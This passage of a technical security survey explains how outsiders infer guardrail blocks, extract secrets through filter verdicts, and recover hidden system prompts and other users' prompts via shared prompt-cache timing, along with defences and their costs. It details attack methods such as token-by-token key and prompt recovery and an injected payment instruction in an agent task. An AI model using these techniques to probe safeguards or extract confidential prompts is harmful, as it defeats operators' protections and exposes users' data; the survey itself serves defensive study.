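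In buffered mode, the reader never receives the chunk that failed the check. The stopping point shows that everything before it passed and that the filter blocked the answer after checking the next chunk. That chunk may not be objectionable by itself. If the filter checks the whole answer so far, a harmless sentence may complete a pattern that began several paragraphs earlier.

Asynchronous mode reveals more, since the reader has usually already received the offending passage when the output stops. How precisely the reader can locate that passage depends on how often the filter checks and how long each check takes. Suppose the model writes 200 characters per second, the filter checks every 50 characters and each check takes 0.15 seconds. The model may write up to 50 characters before the next check and another 30 during it, so the trigger lies within about the last 80 characters, roughly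 one line of text. If the filter checks only every 1,000 characters, the trigger could be anywhere in about the last five seconds of writing.

An answer that breaks off mid-sentence also suggests a block, because a model that declines normally finishes its sentence. A length limit or a lost connection can also cut an answer short, but an API customer can usually rule these out from the stop label. The hardest case for an outsider is a buffered filter that blocks the first chunk. The outsider then sees only an apology, which arrives at about the same time as a short refusal from the model would, so timing helps little and only HTTP signals and wording remain.

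### The guardrail's share of the refusals

Someone who runs the service doesn't need these clues. The guardrail replaces the model's reply with a fixed sentence, so the operator can count exact copies of that sentence as blocks and look for the model's own refusals among the other replies. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (*0%, 45%, or 99%*, 2026) point out that studies of guardrails still tend to publish only the combined total of blocks and refusals.

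Zhang and colleagues calculated the guardrail's share of that total as

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{blocks}}{\text{blocks} + \text{refusals by the model}}$$

They placed WildGuard, a text-only guardrail, in front of two open models that accept both text and images, and sent 100 harmful prompts in each test. The share depended almost entirely on what WildGuard received:

- When the harmful request was in an image, WildGuard received only a neutral placeholder text. It blocked nothing, and its share was 0%.
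- When it received disguised requests in text, exactly as an attacker would send them, it blocked 28 to 30 while the models refused 34 to 44. Its share was 41% to 45%.
- When the researchers gave it the plain request behind the disguise, it blocked 98 and the models refused about one. Its share was 99%.

A deployed guardrail couldn't get that last result, because the attacker has hidden the plain request. But Zhang and colleagues found that the code of several evaluation tools makes it easy to supply the plain request by accident. They don't claim that this has inflated any particular published result.

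The total number of refusals can reveal little about how many came from the guardrail. When the request was in an image, one of the models produced 100 apparent refusals out of 100 behind a guardrail that reads images, and 91 behind a text-only guardrail. The image-reading guardrail had issued 99 of the 100, while the text-only guardrail had issued none of the 91. An operator who chose the text-only guardrail because of those 91 refusals would have been relying entirely on the model.

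The researchers devised this analysis after collecting the data, but they then registered their predictions and confirmed them on 20 new combinations. The block counts are exact, while the refusal counts depend on another language model's judgement of the replies. A second round of judging changed the refusal counts by no more than one percentage point.

A high share still doesn't mean that the guardrail prevented most of the harm. An input filter acts first, so it gets the credit for prompts that the model would have refused anyway. The figures from Cognetti and Krishnamachari make it possible to work out how much of the credit is of this kind. Their tiered guardrail protected a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the 970 prompts ended as follows:

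| Outcome | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Blocked at input | 662 |
| Refused by the model | 15 |
| Blocked at output | 13 |
| Answered | 280 |

The guardrail issued 675 of the 690 rejections (98%), but the model alone had refused 196 of the same prompts. Only 15 of those refusals remained once the guardrail was in place, so the other 181 must be among the guardrail's 662 input blocks. Without the guardrail, the model would have answered the other 494 of the 675 prompts it blocked. By this measure, the guardrail accounts for 72% of the rejections. That share would be lower with a model that refuses more by itself, and a few of the 494 prompts were harmless questions that deserved an answer.

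Even with inside access to the system, recognising a refusal by its wording is error-prone. The researchers used a list of 14 patterns to detect refusals, and it wrongly flagged a good answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties.

### Making blocks and refusals look alike

Operators who want to hide the difference from users should start by giving blocks the same HTTP status code, headers and fields as normal replies, since the HTTP response was among the most reliable signals and is easy to change. This isn't enough, because the combined method also detected guardrails whose blocks didn't show in the HTTP response, and users will soon recognize a stock apology that recurs word for word.

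An operator could instead have a model write each apology, given only the category of the violation and not the blocked prompt. The wording would then vary, and the reply would take about as long as a short refusal. Each block would require generating a few dozen tokens. It is unclear whether this would defeat Hackett and Garraghan's method, since the apologies might still be vaguer than refusals by a model that had read the request.

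Operators who keep the stock apology can delay it, but the delay should match the time the model takes to write its own refusals. Villa and colleagues proposed a different delay for DALL·E, making rejections take as long as successful images. A chatbot that waited 8 seconds to send a one-line apology would stand out, because its model writes such a line in under a second. None of these changes would stop a co-tenant who infers refusals from shared hardware.

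An operator can hide the difference from users and still record it internally. *Persona Guardrail* logs each decision with the rule that applied, the policy version and the time taken, but leaves raw prompts and replies out of its routine metrics. Mindgard likewise advises security teams to confirm that they can tell blocks from refusals in their own systems. It is harder to hide the difference from API customers, who need labels that distinguish the two so they can fix false blocks. OpenAI and Anthropic provide labels for this reason, but an attacker can also become an API customer and see them.

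Even when a guardrail's block and the model's own refusal look identical, users can tell that the service refused the request. Researchers have used only whether requests were refused to identify which guardrail a service runs (Yang, Wu and colleagues, *Peering Behind the Shield*, 2025) or to build a copy of it (*Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, 2025).

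## Secrets inferred from a filter's yes-or-no answers

If a filter's verdict depends on a secret, each verdict reveals something about that secret, even when the replies are uniform in wording and timing. A customer who chooses the requests can then use the filter as an oracle, much as Vaudenay used a server's padding check.

In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) studied leaks of this kind by asking whether an outsider could learn more from a model and its surrounding components, such as filters, than from the model alone. None of their attacks relies on timing. Developers had added some of the leaking components specifically to protect privacy.

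### Filters that block training data

Language models sometimes repeat passages of their training text word for word. To prevent this, a developer can add a filter that compares the output with the training data as the model writes. In the standard design, the filter has a record of every sequence of a certain length, such as 20 tokens, in the training data. If the next token would complete one of those sequences, the model has to use a different token. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had a filter with the same purpose.

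With an exact filter of this kind, any 20-token sequence that the model writes can't have been in the training data. It's harder to infer that a passage was in the training data because the model doesn't write it, since the passage may just be an improbable continuation. Copilot let customers turn the filter off, so Debenedetti and colleagues could compare its output with and without the filter. For a filter that couldn't be turned off, they used prompts that made the passage by far the most probable continuation. If the model still didn't write it, the filter was almost certainly the reason.

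They used this test to estimate when GitHub had collected Copilot's training data. They sampled changes to tqdm, a popular open-source code library, and checked whether Copilot could write the new code with the filter on. It could write every change they tested that was made after October 2021, so they inferred that collection had ended around then. Other OpenAI models of the time had the same cutoff. GitHub hadn't published how the filter worked, but it seemed to look for approximate matches, which may be why the test misjudged several earlier changes.

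### Recovering keys that the model had never seen

Leaking a cutoff date is fairly harmless, and Copilot's training code was already public. For a more serious test, the researchers built their own filter around GPT-Neo, a family of open language models. They added 1,000 private keys of the kind used to log in to servers, each 512 characters long, to the filter's record, but never trained the models on them.

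Every such key file starts with the same header, so the researchers began there, tested which next token the filter would block, added it to the text and repeated. Each test was more than 99.9% accurate, but with over 10,000 possible tokens at each step, an error rate of one in a thousand can still leave about ten wrong candidates. The researchers therefore tried common tokens first and abandoned any path that led to a dead end. They recovered about 90% of the keys, using around 340,000 queries on average. The success rate was almost the same for the smallest model as for one about 20 times its size, as expected if the information came from the filter.

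The claim that an outsider can extract secrets the model hasn't memorised is correct, since these models were never trained on the keys. But the experiment was a simulation with an exact filter, and the researchers had to know the text just before the secret. They did not try to extract keys from Copilot.

Storing the record in an unreadable form doesn't protect the keys in it. The researchers' filter already stored it this way, as a Bloom filter, a compact table that can be used to check whether a sequence is probably on a list but doesn't contain the list itself. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single example can affect the finished model, doesn't help either. The filter blocks a key because it is in the record, however little the key affects the model.

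Hiding data too thoroughly can also reveal it. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) tested a gate that makes a model behave as if it had forgotten certain examples. The paper used five tests to distinguish those examples from ones the model had never seen, and scored the tests by AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. All five scored about 1 before the unlearning. With the gate active, four dropped to about 0.25, because the gate made the forgotten examples look less familiar than text the model had never seen. Those four tests were then usually wrong, so someone who knows about the gate can reverse their answers and score about 0.75.

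### Filters that remember other customers' queries

Someone trying to fool an image classifier often sends it many slightly different versions of a picture. Blacklight, a defence against this, stores a fingerprint of every picture it receives and rejects near-copies. It compares pictures across all customers, because an attacker could otherwise spread the versions over several accounts. Anyone with a copy of a picture can therefore upload it, and if it is rejected, somebody has probably sent it before.

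Debenedetti and colleagues submitted 1,000 small images to stand in for other users' queries. They then tested those images and 1,000 others, and correctly identified whether each had been submitted before. Real traffic would probably contain some near-duplicates, which would cause a few errors. The outsider must also already have the image and can test it only once, because the test adds it to the record. But one test is enough to find out whether, say, a particular leaked photograph has been sent to the service.

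Text services have similar designs. If a company records all its model's outputs so that people can check whether a text came from the model, they can also check whether another user received that text. *TwinGate* (2026) is a filter meant to catch people who split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts and send them through accounts that nobody can link. According to *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026), TwinGate finds similar earlier requests in one index for the whole service and applies its decisions on them to the new request. In principle, a customer whose harmless request gets blocked could suspect that somebody else had asked for something similar. The block would be much weaker evidence than a Blacklight rejection, because many different requests can have similar meanings.

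As with the rejection cache proposed for DALL·E, keeping a separate memory for each user prevents the leak. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested a filter that keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, so one user's verdicts depend only on that user's history. But an attacker who opens a new account starts with no history.

### How many answers a secret takes

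A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, which means that at best it halves the number of possibilities. To identify one of $N$ equally likely secrets with certainty, an outsider needs at least

$$n = \lceil \log_2 N \rceil$$

answers in the worst case. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, or 13.3 bits, so it takes at least 14 answers. Thirteen could distinguish only 8,192 codes.

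An outsider can find the secret code in 14 queries only if one query can test a whole set of codes. Suppose a filter blocks any reply that contains the secret. If a reply can list 5,000 codes, a block shows that the secret is among them, and the next query can test half of those. If each query can test only one complete code, finding the secret takes up to 9,999 queries, since the last code follows by elimination. Nearly every answer is then a predictable "no", and the first gives only about 0.0015 bits of information on average.

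Some filters also confirm parts of a secret. An outsider who can test each digit separately needs at most nine queries per digit, or 36 for all four. The keys in the GPT-Neo experiment were vulnerable because the filter confirmed them a token at a time, so an attacker did not have to guess all 512 characters at once, which would have been infeasible.

| What one query can test | Most queries needed | Time at 100 queries a day |
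|---|---|---|
| Any set of codes | 14 | Less than a day |
| One digit | 36 | Less than a day |
| One complete code | 9,999 | 100 days |

Rate limits work well when each query reveals little. At 100 queries a day, the 340,000 queries needed to recover a private key would take more than nine years, compared with less than ten hours at ten a second. A limit can't stop someone from checking whether another customer has sent a certain picture, because that takes one query. Limits also usually apply to each account, so an outsider with ten accounts could test every four-digit code in ten days. A limit low enough to stop a patient outsider would also stop a programmer whose coding assistant sends requests all day.

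Tests of output filters can miss this leak. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), Deep, Emmons and colleagues put three secrets in a system prompt and had another model try to extract them. Every defence that relied on the model to protect the secrets eventually failed. The paper reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks against a filter that blocked replies containing parts of the system prompt. But the researchers checked only whether replies contained secrets or other prompt text, so a block counted as a success for the filter even if it confirmed a correct guess. This matters little if the secret is a long random token and the filter reacts only to the whole token, but it could matter a lot if the secret is a short code or the filter also reacts to fragments. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for testing such defences.

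### Refusals that give a reason

People whose harmless requests are blocked need to know why so they can correct them, and auditors need to know which rule a filter applied to judge whether it applied the rule consistently. But a reason gives an outsider more information than a block alone. If a service names one of eight categories when it blocks a request, it has nine possible responses, including approval, and each can carry up to 3.2 bits. In principle, five responses could identify a four-digit code, though real categories would rarely divide the possibilities evenly enough.

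Man, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *FORK*, studied this conflict in agents. Their guardrail checks each action an agent proposes, and an attacker can read the message it sends after a rejection. In their main example, a user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. An attacker has added a line to the notice telling the agent to pay into a different account, and the guardrail rejects the payment. The researchers compare three possible messages:

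- A fixed message that the request can't be completed gives the attacker little, but the agent abandons the rent increase too.
- An explanation that a new recipient must appear in two transaction records tells the attacker to forge a second record.
- A reminder that the user asked to change the amount and not the recipient lets the agent correct the payment, without giving the attacker a condition to fake.

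In five attempts at this task, the agent never completed the rent increase after the fixed message, but completed it four times with FORK's messages.

FORK's guardrail is a language model with written rules for deciding what to block and what to tell the agent. Another model revised the rules over several rounds of attacks by an opponent that read every rejection message. In the main benchmark, averaged over three agents, the attacker succeeded in 78.4% of scenarios without a guardrail, 55.0% with the best competing guardrail and 14.1% with FORK.

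Those figures don't show how much the careful messages contributed, because FORK also decides what to block. The paper's comparison with simpler versions of the same guardrail is more informative. These results are for one agent, Qwen3-Next-80B, with the smaller model Qwen3-32B as the guardrail:

| Guardrail | Attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 73.8% |
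| Without learned rules, fixed message | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Without learned rules, explanation | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| FORK | 31.1% | 68.4% |

The fixed message alone provided almost all the protection. Explanations raised the attack success rate by 9 percentage points, even though the guardrail was told not to reveal how it detected problems, and they helped users very little. FORK removed most of that added risk and let the agent complete more of the users' tasks. The gain was larger with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the guardrail. Attacks succeeded about as often with FORK (22.1%) as with the fixed message (22.8%), but the share of users' tasks completed rose from 64.0% to 86.1%.

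FORK makes giving explanations about as safe as withholding them, and considerably more useful. The evidence comes from one training run and one agent, the one that attacks derailed most often. With the smaller guardrail model, the agent completed fewer of the users' tasks than with no guardrail.

Man and colleagues don't claim to hide the guardrail's decision, since the attacker can see whether an action went through. One of FORK's learned rules covers confidential lists, such as approved payment destinations. The message may tell the user that the destination they named isn't approved, but it may not confirm or deny any others, because a series of denials would reveal the list. An attacker who can propose one destination at a time could still work out part of the list from the decisions. For auditors, the guardrail records its full reasoning in a log that neither the agent nor the attacker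 can read.

### What the defences cost

Omitting the reason is the easiest way to make answers less informative, but it hurts users whose requests the filter blocked by mistake. An operator can also make the verdicts less reliable. If a filter gave the wrong answer at random 10% of the time, each answer would reveal at most 0.53 bits, and finding a four-digit code would take at least 25 answers on average instead of about 13. That extra protection isn't worth giving every user a wrong verdict one time in ten. For Blacklight, Debenedetti and colleagues suggest rejecting a picture only after a random number of similar ones. They didn't test the idea, and it would give real attackers some extra attempts.

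A service can also replace the blocked answer with a harmless one. Jiang, Jin and He (2024), in *PromptKeeper*, point out that someone can guess the system prompt, ask the model to repeat the guess and treat a refusal as confirmation that it was close. Their defence checks whether a reply depends too much on the real system prompt. If it does, the model answers again with a generic prompt of similar length, so the user gets an ordinary reply. That reply may ignore the operator's instructions, and generating it takes extra time, which could create a timing leak unless the service also delays its other replies. The check needs the complete reply, so the service can't stream its replies.

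In theory, detecting repeated probing does not affect occasional users. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that links similar queries within a session and looks for patterns typical of attempts to extract a system prompt. In tests that mixed attacks with ordinary queries, it caught 91% to 100% of the attacks, raised false alarms in up to 3.4% of harmless cases, and added an average delay of 33 milliseconds per query. If one session in 1,000 were an attack and the 3.4% false-alarm rate applied to whole sessions, the service would flag about 34 harmless sessions for every attack. A simpler detector that *TwinGate* used for comparison had a false-alarm rate above 10%. Detectors of this kind should work best against someone who tries thousands of similar guesses. They have much less evidence to use if an attacker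 needs only 14 queries, and Nayan and colleagues exclude attackers who spread their queries over several accounts.

The most reliable defence is to keep the secret out of the filter. If a developer removes all private keys from the training data before building the model and the filter, neither can reveal them, but the developer has to find every key first. Deep and colleagues advise operators to keep secrets out of prompts where possible and to enforce access rules in ordinary application code. A login page that checks a four-digit code also gives yes-or-no answers, but it tests one complete code at a time and can lock the account after five failures, which leaves a 0.05% chance of guessing the code. The system prompt is harder to remove because the model can't follow instructions it isn't given, but Jiang and colleagues note that withholding the prompt from the model is the only way to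 keep it perfectly private.

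## Hidden prompts inferred from shared prompt caches

An operator usually sends the model the same system prompt with every request, so a prompt cache saves a lot of computation. If customers share that cache, a customer who gets an unusually fast reply can infer that somebody else recently sent the same text.

### What the cache stores

Before a model generates any output, it processes the whole prompt in a step called prefill. For each token, every layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. The KV cache stores these keys and values.

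A token's keys and values depend on that token and everything before it, but on nothing after it. Suppose two customers send these prompts:

- "You are a support bot. Never discuss refunds."
- "You are a support bot. Never discuss prices."

The keys and values are identical up to the word "discuss", so the service can compute them once and use them for both customers. It has to compute those for the last word separately. If the second prompt began with "Today is Monday", the service could reuse nothing, even if the rest matched word for word, because the new opening would change the keys and values of every later token.

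Reuse shortens the time to first token because the service skips part of the prefill. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, model the time for an uncached prompt as a fixed cost $a$ plus a cost $b$ for each of its $L$ tokens. If $h$ tokens come from the cache, the time is roughly

$$T \approx a + b(L-h)$$

At 0.1 milliseconds per token, a cached beginning of 4,000 tokens saves 0.4 seconds, but the saving isn't always visible. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) found that the timing gap between cached and uncached prompts grew with the length of the shared beginning and the size of the model. The gap was negligible for a model with half a billion parameters, and it disappeared on busy servers, where queueing took up most of the time.

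Some services give the number of cached tokens in the usage report, so their customers don't need to time anything. Providers charge less for cached tokens, and customers need the number to check their bills. But if another customer's request put those tokens in the cache, the number also reveals something about that customer.

### Testing for a known prompt

In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) used four requests to test whether two customers share a cache. They controlled both accounts, here called Alice's and Bob's, and wrote a long random prompt that nobody else could have sent.

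1. Alice sends the prompt, and the service reports no cached tokens.
2. Bob sends the same prompt. If the service reports cached tokens, they came from Alice's request.
3. Alice sends it again. Cached tokens here confirm that the service stored the prompt at all.
4. Bob sends an unrelated random prompt. The service should report no cached tokens, which rules out a counter that always shows some.

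A real outsider would send only the second request, with a prompt they suspect somebody else is using. They must already have the text, but confirming it can still be useful. Someone with a supposedly leaked system prompt could find out whether it is genuine, and a competitor could learn that a confidential template is in use. The test doesn't identify the customer who sent the prompt, and it works only until the cache entry expires, which takes minutes to days depending on the service.

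Services often cache the beginning of a prompt only if that beginning exceeds a minimum length. Sun and colleagues observed minimums of 256 and 1,024 tokens. Short system prompts may fall below these, but software agents' instructions rarely do. Sun and colleagues examined 17 public agent prompts from Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode, each containing 1,559 to 8,794 tokens of text that an outsider could reproduce exactly.

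### Recovering an unknown prompt token by token

An outsider who knows only the beginning of a system prompt can try to guess the rest. Suppose the known part is "You are a support bot." and the hidden continuation is "Never discuss pending lawsuits", with each word a single token. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $6 \times 10^{18}$ four-token continuations. But the outsider can use the cache to check each token separately, as with the filter around GPT-Neo, so guessing in random order would take only about 25,000 attempts per token on average, or 100,000 in total.

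Most of those attempts would be absurd, since few sentences continue with "Never discuss giraffe". A language model can rank the possible next tokens by probability so that the outsider tries the likely ones first. The number of guesses is then the sum of the correct tokens' ranks. With invented but plausible ranks, the toy prompt takes 108:

| Hidden token | Rank among likely continuations |
|---|---|
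| Never | 6 |
| discuss | 14 |
| pending | 85 |
| lawsuits | 3 |

A guessing model trained on the prompt's subject ranks the right tokens higher. Promptfoo's *LLM Security Database* lists an attack in which a guessing model tuned by reinforcement learning reduced the number of requests per token by a factor of up to 12.48.

Guessing is harder than the number of guesses suggests, because one extra cached token saves very little time. At 0.1 milliseconds per token and a spread of 20 milliseconds between measurements, the sample-size formula from the first section gives about 627,000 requests per group. An outsider who knows the text after the missing word can increase the time difference by including that text in each guess, because a correct guess will then match the known text as well. With 500 known tokens after the gap, the difference grows to about 50 milliseconds. Some servers also give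 priority to the request with the longest cached beginning, so an outsider can submit several guesses at once and see which one the server answers first.

Repeating a guess is harder here than in the DALL·E experiments because every guess enters the cache, so a wrong guess will look right the second time. To correct for this, Sun and colleagues compared each result with a second history that contained the attacker's requests but none of the victim's.

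The cache may also store tokens in blocks that match only as a whole. If a block contains three unknown tokens with ten plausible candidates each, the outsider may need 1,000 guesses instead of 30. On one commercial route, Sun and colleagues recovered eight consecutive tokens of a target they had planted. The target carried 16 bits of information, equivalent to four equally likely options at each position. This result shows that the method can work on a live service, but an unknown system prompt would be much harder to recover. Sun and colleagues warn against treating coarse blocks, changing routes or rate limits as security measures, since providers don't maintain them for that purpose.

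### The first attacks

*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) described timing side channels in shared caches and used them to infer system prompts and other users' prompts. Later that year, Zheng, Han and colleagues published *InputSnatch*, which fills in the missing fields of prompts that follow a template. PromptPeek, which Wu, Zhang and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, uses a language model on the attacker's own computer to propose candidates.

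Chu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, collected the reported results:

| Attack | Success rate | Requests per token |
|---|---|---|
| Early Bird | 89% | about 113 |
| InputSnatch | 43% to 100%, depending on the area of law | not reported |
| PromptPeek | 95% to 99%, depending on how much of the prompt was unknown | 148 to 306 |

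These figures aren't directly comparable because the attacks targeted different kinds of text. All three attacks work only if the attacker shares a cache with the victim, the victim's entry stays in the cache until the attacker has finished guessing, and the right answer is among the candidates.

The success rates also depend heavily on the model. When Yan and Zhang reran Early Bird with a pool of 467 candidate tokens, it succeeded in 92.4% of cases against a model with 14 billion parameters, 33.4% with 8 billion and 6.2% with 1.8 billion. InputSnatch, which had to find a patient's name and medical condition from 500 possibilities for each, fell from 59.4% on the largest model to zero on the smallest. An attack that relied on response order instead of exact times succeeded in 68% to 82% of cases on all three models, so using a small model is not a safe defence.

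*InputSnatch* also covers semantic caches, which return a stored answer when a new question is similar enough to an old one. The service then skips the model, so the time difference is much larger. In Yan and Zhang's tests, it was about 70 to 450 milliseconds. An attacker who knew the ten possible medical topics identified the topic of another user's question in 96% to 99% of trials. Semantic caches are a greater danger to users' questions than to system prompts, because the attacker doesn't have to reproduce the exact wording.

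### The audit of commercial services

These experiments showed what an attacker could do on a server with a shared cache. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested commercial providers for cache sharing in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* and found that seven, including OpenAI, shared caches across all users.

An audit of this kind compares two sets of response times. For the first, the auditor sends new random prompts, which can't be in the cache. For the second, one account sends a random prompt and another account then sends a prompt with the same beginning. If the second set differs from the first, the accounts share a cache.

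The auditor can compare the sets with the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Let $F_1(t)$ and $F_2(t)$ be the shares of responses in each set that arrive within $t$ seconds. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

$$D = \max_t |F_1(t) - F_2(t)|$$

Unlike a comparison of averages, this test doesn't require the times to follow a bell curve, and a few very slow replies can't distort it much. For two sets of $n$ measurements, the probability of a gap at least this large when there is no real difference is approximately

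$$p \approx 2e^{-nD^2}$$

Gu and colleagues counted a result as significant only if $p$ was below $10^{-8}$, or one in 100 million. With 250 measurements in each set, $p$ is that low only if the curves differ by at least about 28 percentage points at some time $t$. A service could therefore share its cache and still pass the audit if the speed-up were small compared with the noise.

Gu and colleagues also inferred from the audit that OpenAI's embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, lets each token draw only on the text before it, as a chatbot's model does. OpenAI hadn't published this. Some embedding models let each token draw on later words too, which makes a cached beginning useless once the ending changes. The timings suggested that OpenAI's model could reuse a cached beginning even after the ending changed.

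*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports that most providers have since separated their caches by account or organisation. Fahey ran a similar audit in November and December 2025 on one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks, and found no sharing between accounts that called the providers directly. He also checked the reported number of cached tokens, which helped because Groq's cached replies were slower on average than its uncached ones.

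### Where providers draw the boundary

Pennas and colleagues list the boundaries that the main services now apply:

| Service | Who shares a cache |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Members of one organisation |
| Anthropic | Members of one workspace, a subdivision of an organisation |
| Azure OpenAI | Users of one subscription |
| Amazon Bedrock | Users of one account |
| Google Vertex AI | Users of one project |
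| vLLM, open-source software for running models | Everyone, unless the operator turns on isolation |

Anthropic's narrower boundary applies to its own API. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud it is the whole organisation, as Sun and colleagues note.

vLLM's developers added optional isolation after a security advisory about cache timing. The operator attaches an extra value, called a salt, to each request, and two requests can share cached results only if their salts match. With one salt per customer, customers can't detect each other's prompts. One salt for a whole company lets its employees share a cache while keeping others out.

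These boundaries separate the provider's customers, but if a company builds an app with one API account, all the app's users fall within the same boundary. Those users can't easily test guesses about the system prompt, because the app puts the real one before whatever they type. They might be able to test guesses about one another's messages, which follow the same system prompt. To test guesses about the system prompt, an outsider has to control the start of the request and share the operator's cache. A stranger with a separate OpenAI account no longer shares that cache, but a colleague in the same organisation may, and so may another customer of a server that runs vLLM without salts.

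### Relays that merge their customers

Another way into the same cache is through a relay, a company that forwards requests to many providers and sends each customer a single bill. OpenRouter is a large one. A relay often sends all its customers' requests through its own account, so the provider treats those customers as one organisation.

In Fahey's tests, OpenRouter accounts that had separate caches when they called the providers directly shared one when they went through OpenRouter. Groq reported cached tokens from the other account in every test. Fireworks didn't report cached tokens, but the timing difference was unmistakable. On OpenAI, only 4.8% of requests showed the leak. The leak disappeared at all three providers when customers supplied their own provider accounts through OpenRouter. Fahey reported the problem in November 2025. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see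 his code, but he received no further response after granting access.

In a larger study published in August 2026, Sun and colleagues still found cache sharing between accounts for 12 of the 28 model listings they tested on OpenRouter. Those 12 listings carried about a third of the traffic in their sample. The researchers also tested five open-source programs that companies can use to run their own relays. None gave each customer a separate provider account by default, and all five leaked when customers shared one.

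A relay can't easily fix this by opening more accounts. Anthropic allows 100 workspaces per organisation, so a relay with more than 100 customers has to put some of them in the same workspace. OpenAI doesn't sell additional organisations through self-service. The relay can instead put a different identifier for each customer into the prompt, which prevents customers from sharing cached copies of the text after it. Sun and colleagues estimate that this would raise costs by only 1.7% to 2.5% if the identifier came after the public instructions shared by many customers. But everything before the identifier stays shared, so confidential instructions have to come after it.

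### What the defences cost

Giving every customer a separate cache stops customers from detecting each other's prompts, but the service then has to process common text again for each of them. In tests by Chu and colleagues, this increased the time to the first token by 2% to 9% with a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8% to 39% with a 70-billion-parameter model. Yan and Zhang measured increases of 44% to 46% with their 14-billion-parameter model. The added delay depends on how much text customers have in common. In the three collections of prompts that Chu and colleagues examined, the rate of cache reuse ranged from 9% to 63% across users and from 0% to 31% within a single user's prompts. Isolation would add little delay for customers with long prompts of their own.

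SafeKV, proposed by Chu and colleagues, isolates only sensitive text. It keeps each new cache entry private until the entry passes background checks by pattern rules and language models. Compared with full isolation, it reduced the added delay by up to 41% and let the server handle up to 2.66 times as many requests. A secret that the checks miss becomes shareable, although SafeKV also monitors for suspicious reuse. In a version built by Pennas and colleagues, the checks missed about 3% of prompts with personal information, including hints such as a remark about collecting insulin every week. SafeKV's categories mainly cover data about people and their devices, so a list of topics that a chatbot must avoid might pass as harmless unless the operator added a rule for it.

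CacheSolidarity, first called PrefixWall, records who created each cache entry and flags an entry when a second customer reuses it. It doesn't examine the text. Once an entry is flagged, other customers can use it but not the original customer's continuation of it. An attacker who tries different names in a known template therefore gets one useful guess, because the first attempt flags the template. The tracking takes 0.007 milliseconds per request, and performance stayed within 5% to 10% of a fully shared cache.

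The first guess can still succeed, and in simulations by Pennas and colleagues it recovered the secret in 1.5% to 5% of the prompts that contained one. The system also can't protect a secret in the first cache entry, because there is no earlier entry to flag. An optional setting turns the protection off when the server is so busy that timing reveals little. The administrator has to choose that threshold. In the researchers' test, a threshold of about 60% or higher stopped every attack, but that figure comes from one model on one graphics processor and may not hold elsewhere.

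Yan and Zhang's system, Mirage, keeps using the cached result but delays the reply so that it looks uncached. It counts how many different continuations each account tries after a sensitive prompt beginning. By default, it doesn't delay the reply to the first. If a second follows quickly, Mirage delays every reply for that beginning until its time to first token reaches the slow end of the range for uncached prompts. It also shifts the later tokens by the same amount, because a burst of tokens after the delay would reveal it. If the attacker sends many guesses at once, Mirage returns the replies in random order.

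Villa and colleagues proposed a similar delay for DALL·E, drawn at random from the times of successful replies. Yan and Zhang also tried randomly drawn delays, but a classifier could still partly distinguish cached from uncached replies, with an AUC of 0.67, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Delaying nearly all replies to the same slow response time reduced the AUC to 0.53. A classifier that used every token's timing did somewhat better, with an AUC of up to 0.63 on the largest model. None of the three attacks Yan and Zhang tested against Mirage succeeded more than 0.4% of the time.

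The delay uses no extra computation, because the server can work on other requests while a finished reply waits. For public text, Mirage added less than 1.5% to the time to first token. A sensitive request normally took 150 milliseconds, but took 418 while someone was probing the same beginning. With many customers and an 8-billion-parameter model, the server handled about 1.6 times as many requests as with separate caches. These measurements come from the Mirage paper itself, and a provider would have to recalibrate the delays for its own traffic.

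Like CacheSolidarity, Mirage allows one free guess, which is enough for someone who already has the text, such as an outsider with a leaked system prompt. They don't need to try a series of continuations, so a defence that looks for such a series won't stop them. Mirage can remove the free guess by delaying even the first sensitive request, but then legitimate users wait as well. Because it keeps a separate count for each authenticated account, someone with 50 accounts could probably get 50 free guesses. Separate caches don't have either problem.

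### Filter rules in the system prompt

Many operators write their filter rules into the system prompt, such as a list of topics the model must refuse to discuss. These rules are an unusually good target for a cache attack. The operator sends them with every request, so steady traffic keeps them in the cache. They are often long enough to exceed the minimum length, and their wording is more predictable than a password's. Someone who recovers the list learns what the operator forbids and how the rules are worded, without sending any request that the filter might block or log.

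A shared prompt cache does not expose rules written in a separate guardrail's code, because those rules never enter the main model's prompt. If the guardrail is itself a language model with written instructions, those instructions may also be cached, but an outsider could test guesses about them only by sending their own prompts to a model that shares that cache.

Some newer defences don't account for filter rules because they treat system prompts as ordinary shared text. Mirage, for example, lists system prompts among the public text that it doesn't delay. It does let an operator mark a template as sensitive, which is worth doing if the template contains filter rules.

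Operators can also protect the rules without the provider's help. NVIDIA's *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache* advises developers to put a unique session identifier early in the prompt, so that requests from different sessions stop matching at that point. The identifier protects the rules only if it comes before them, but the service then has to process the rules again in every session. If the operator instead put the same long random string there in every request, its users could still share the cached rules, but an outsider would have to guess the string before testing any of them. This works best on a service with a minimum length of 1,024 tokens, where the outsider can't confirm the string piece by piece. It doesn't protect against someone who can get the model to repeat its instructions.

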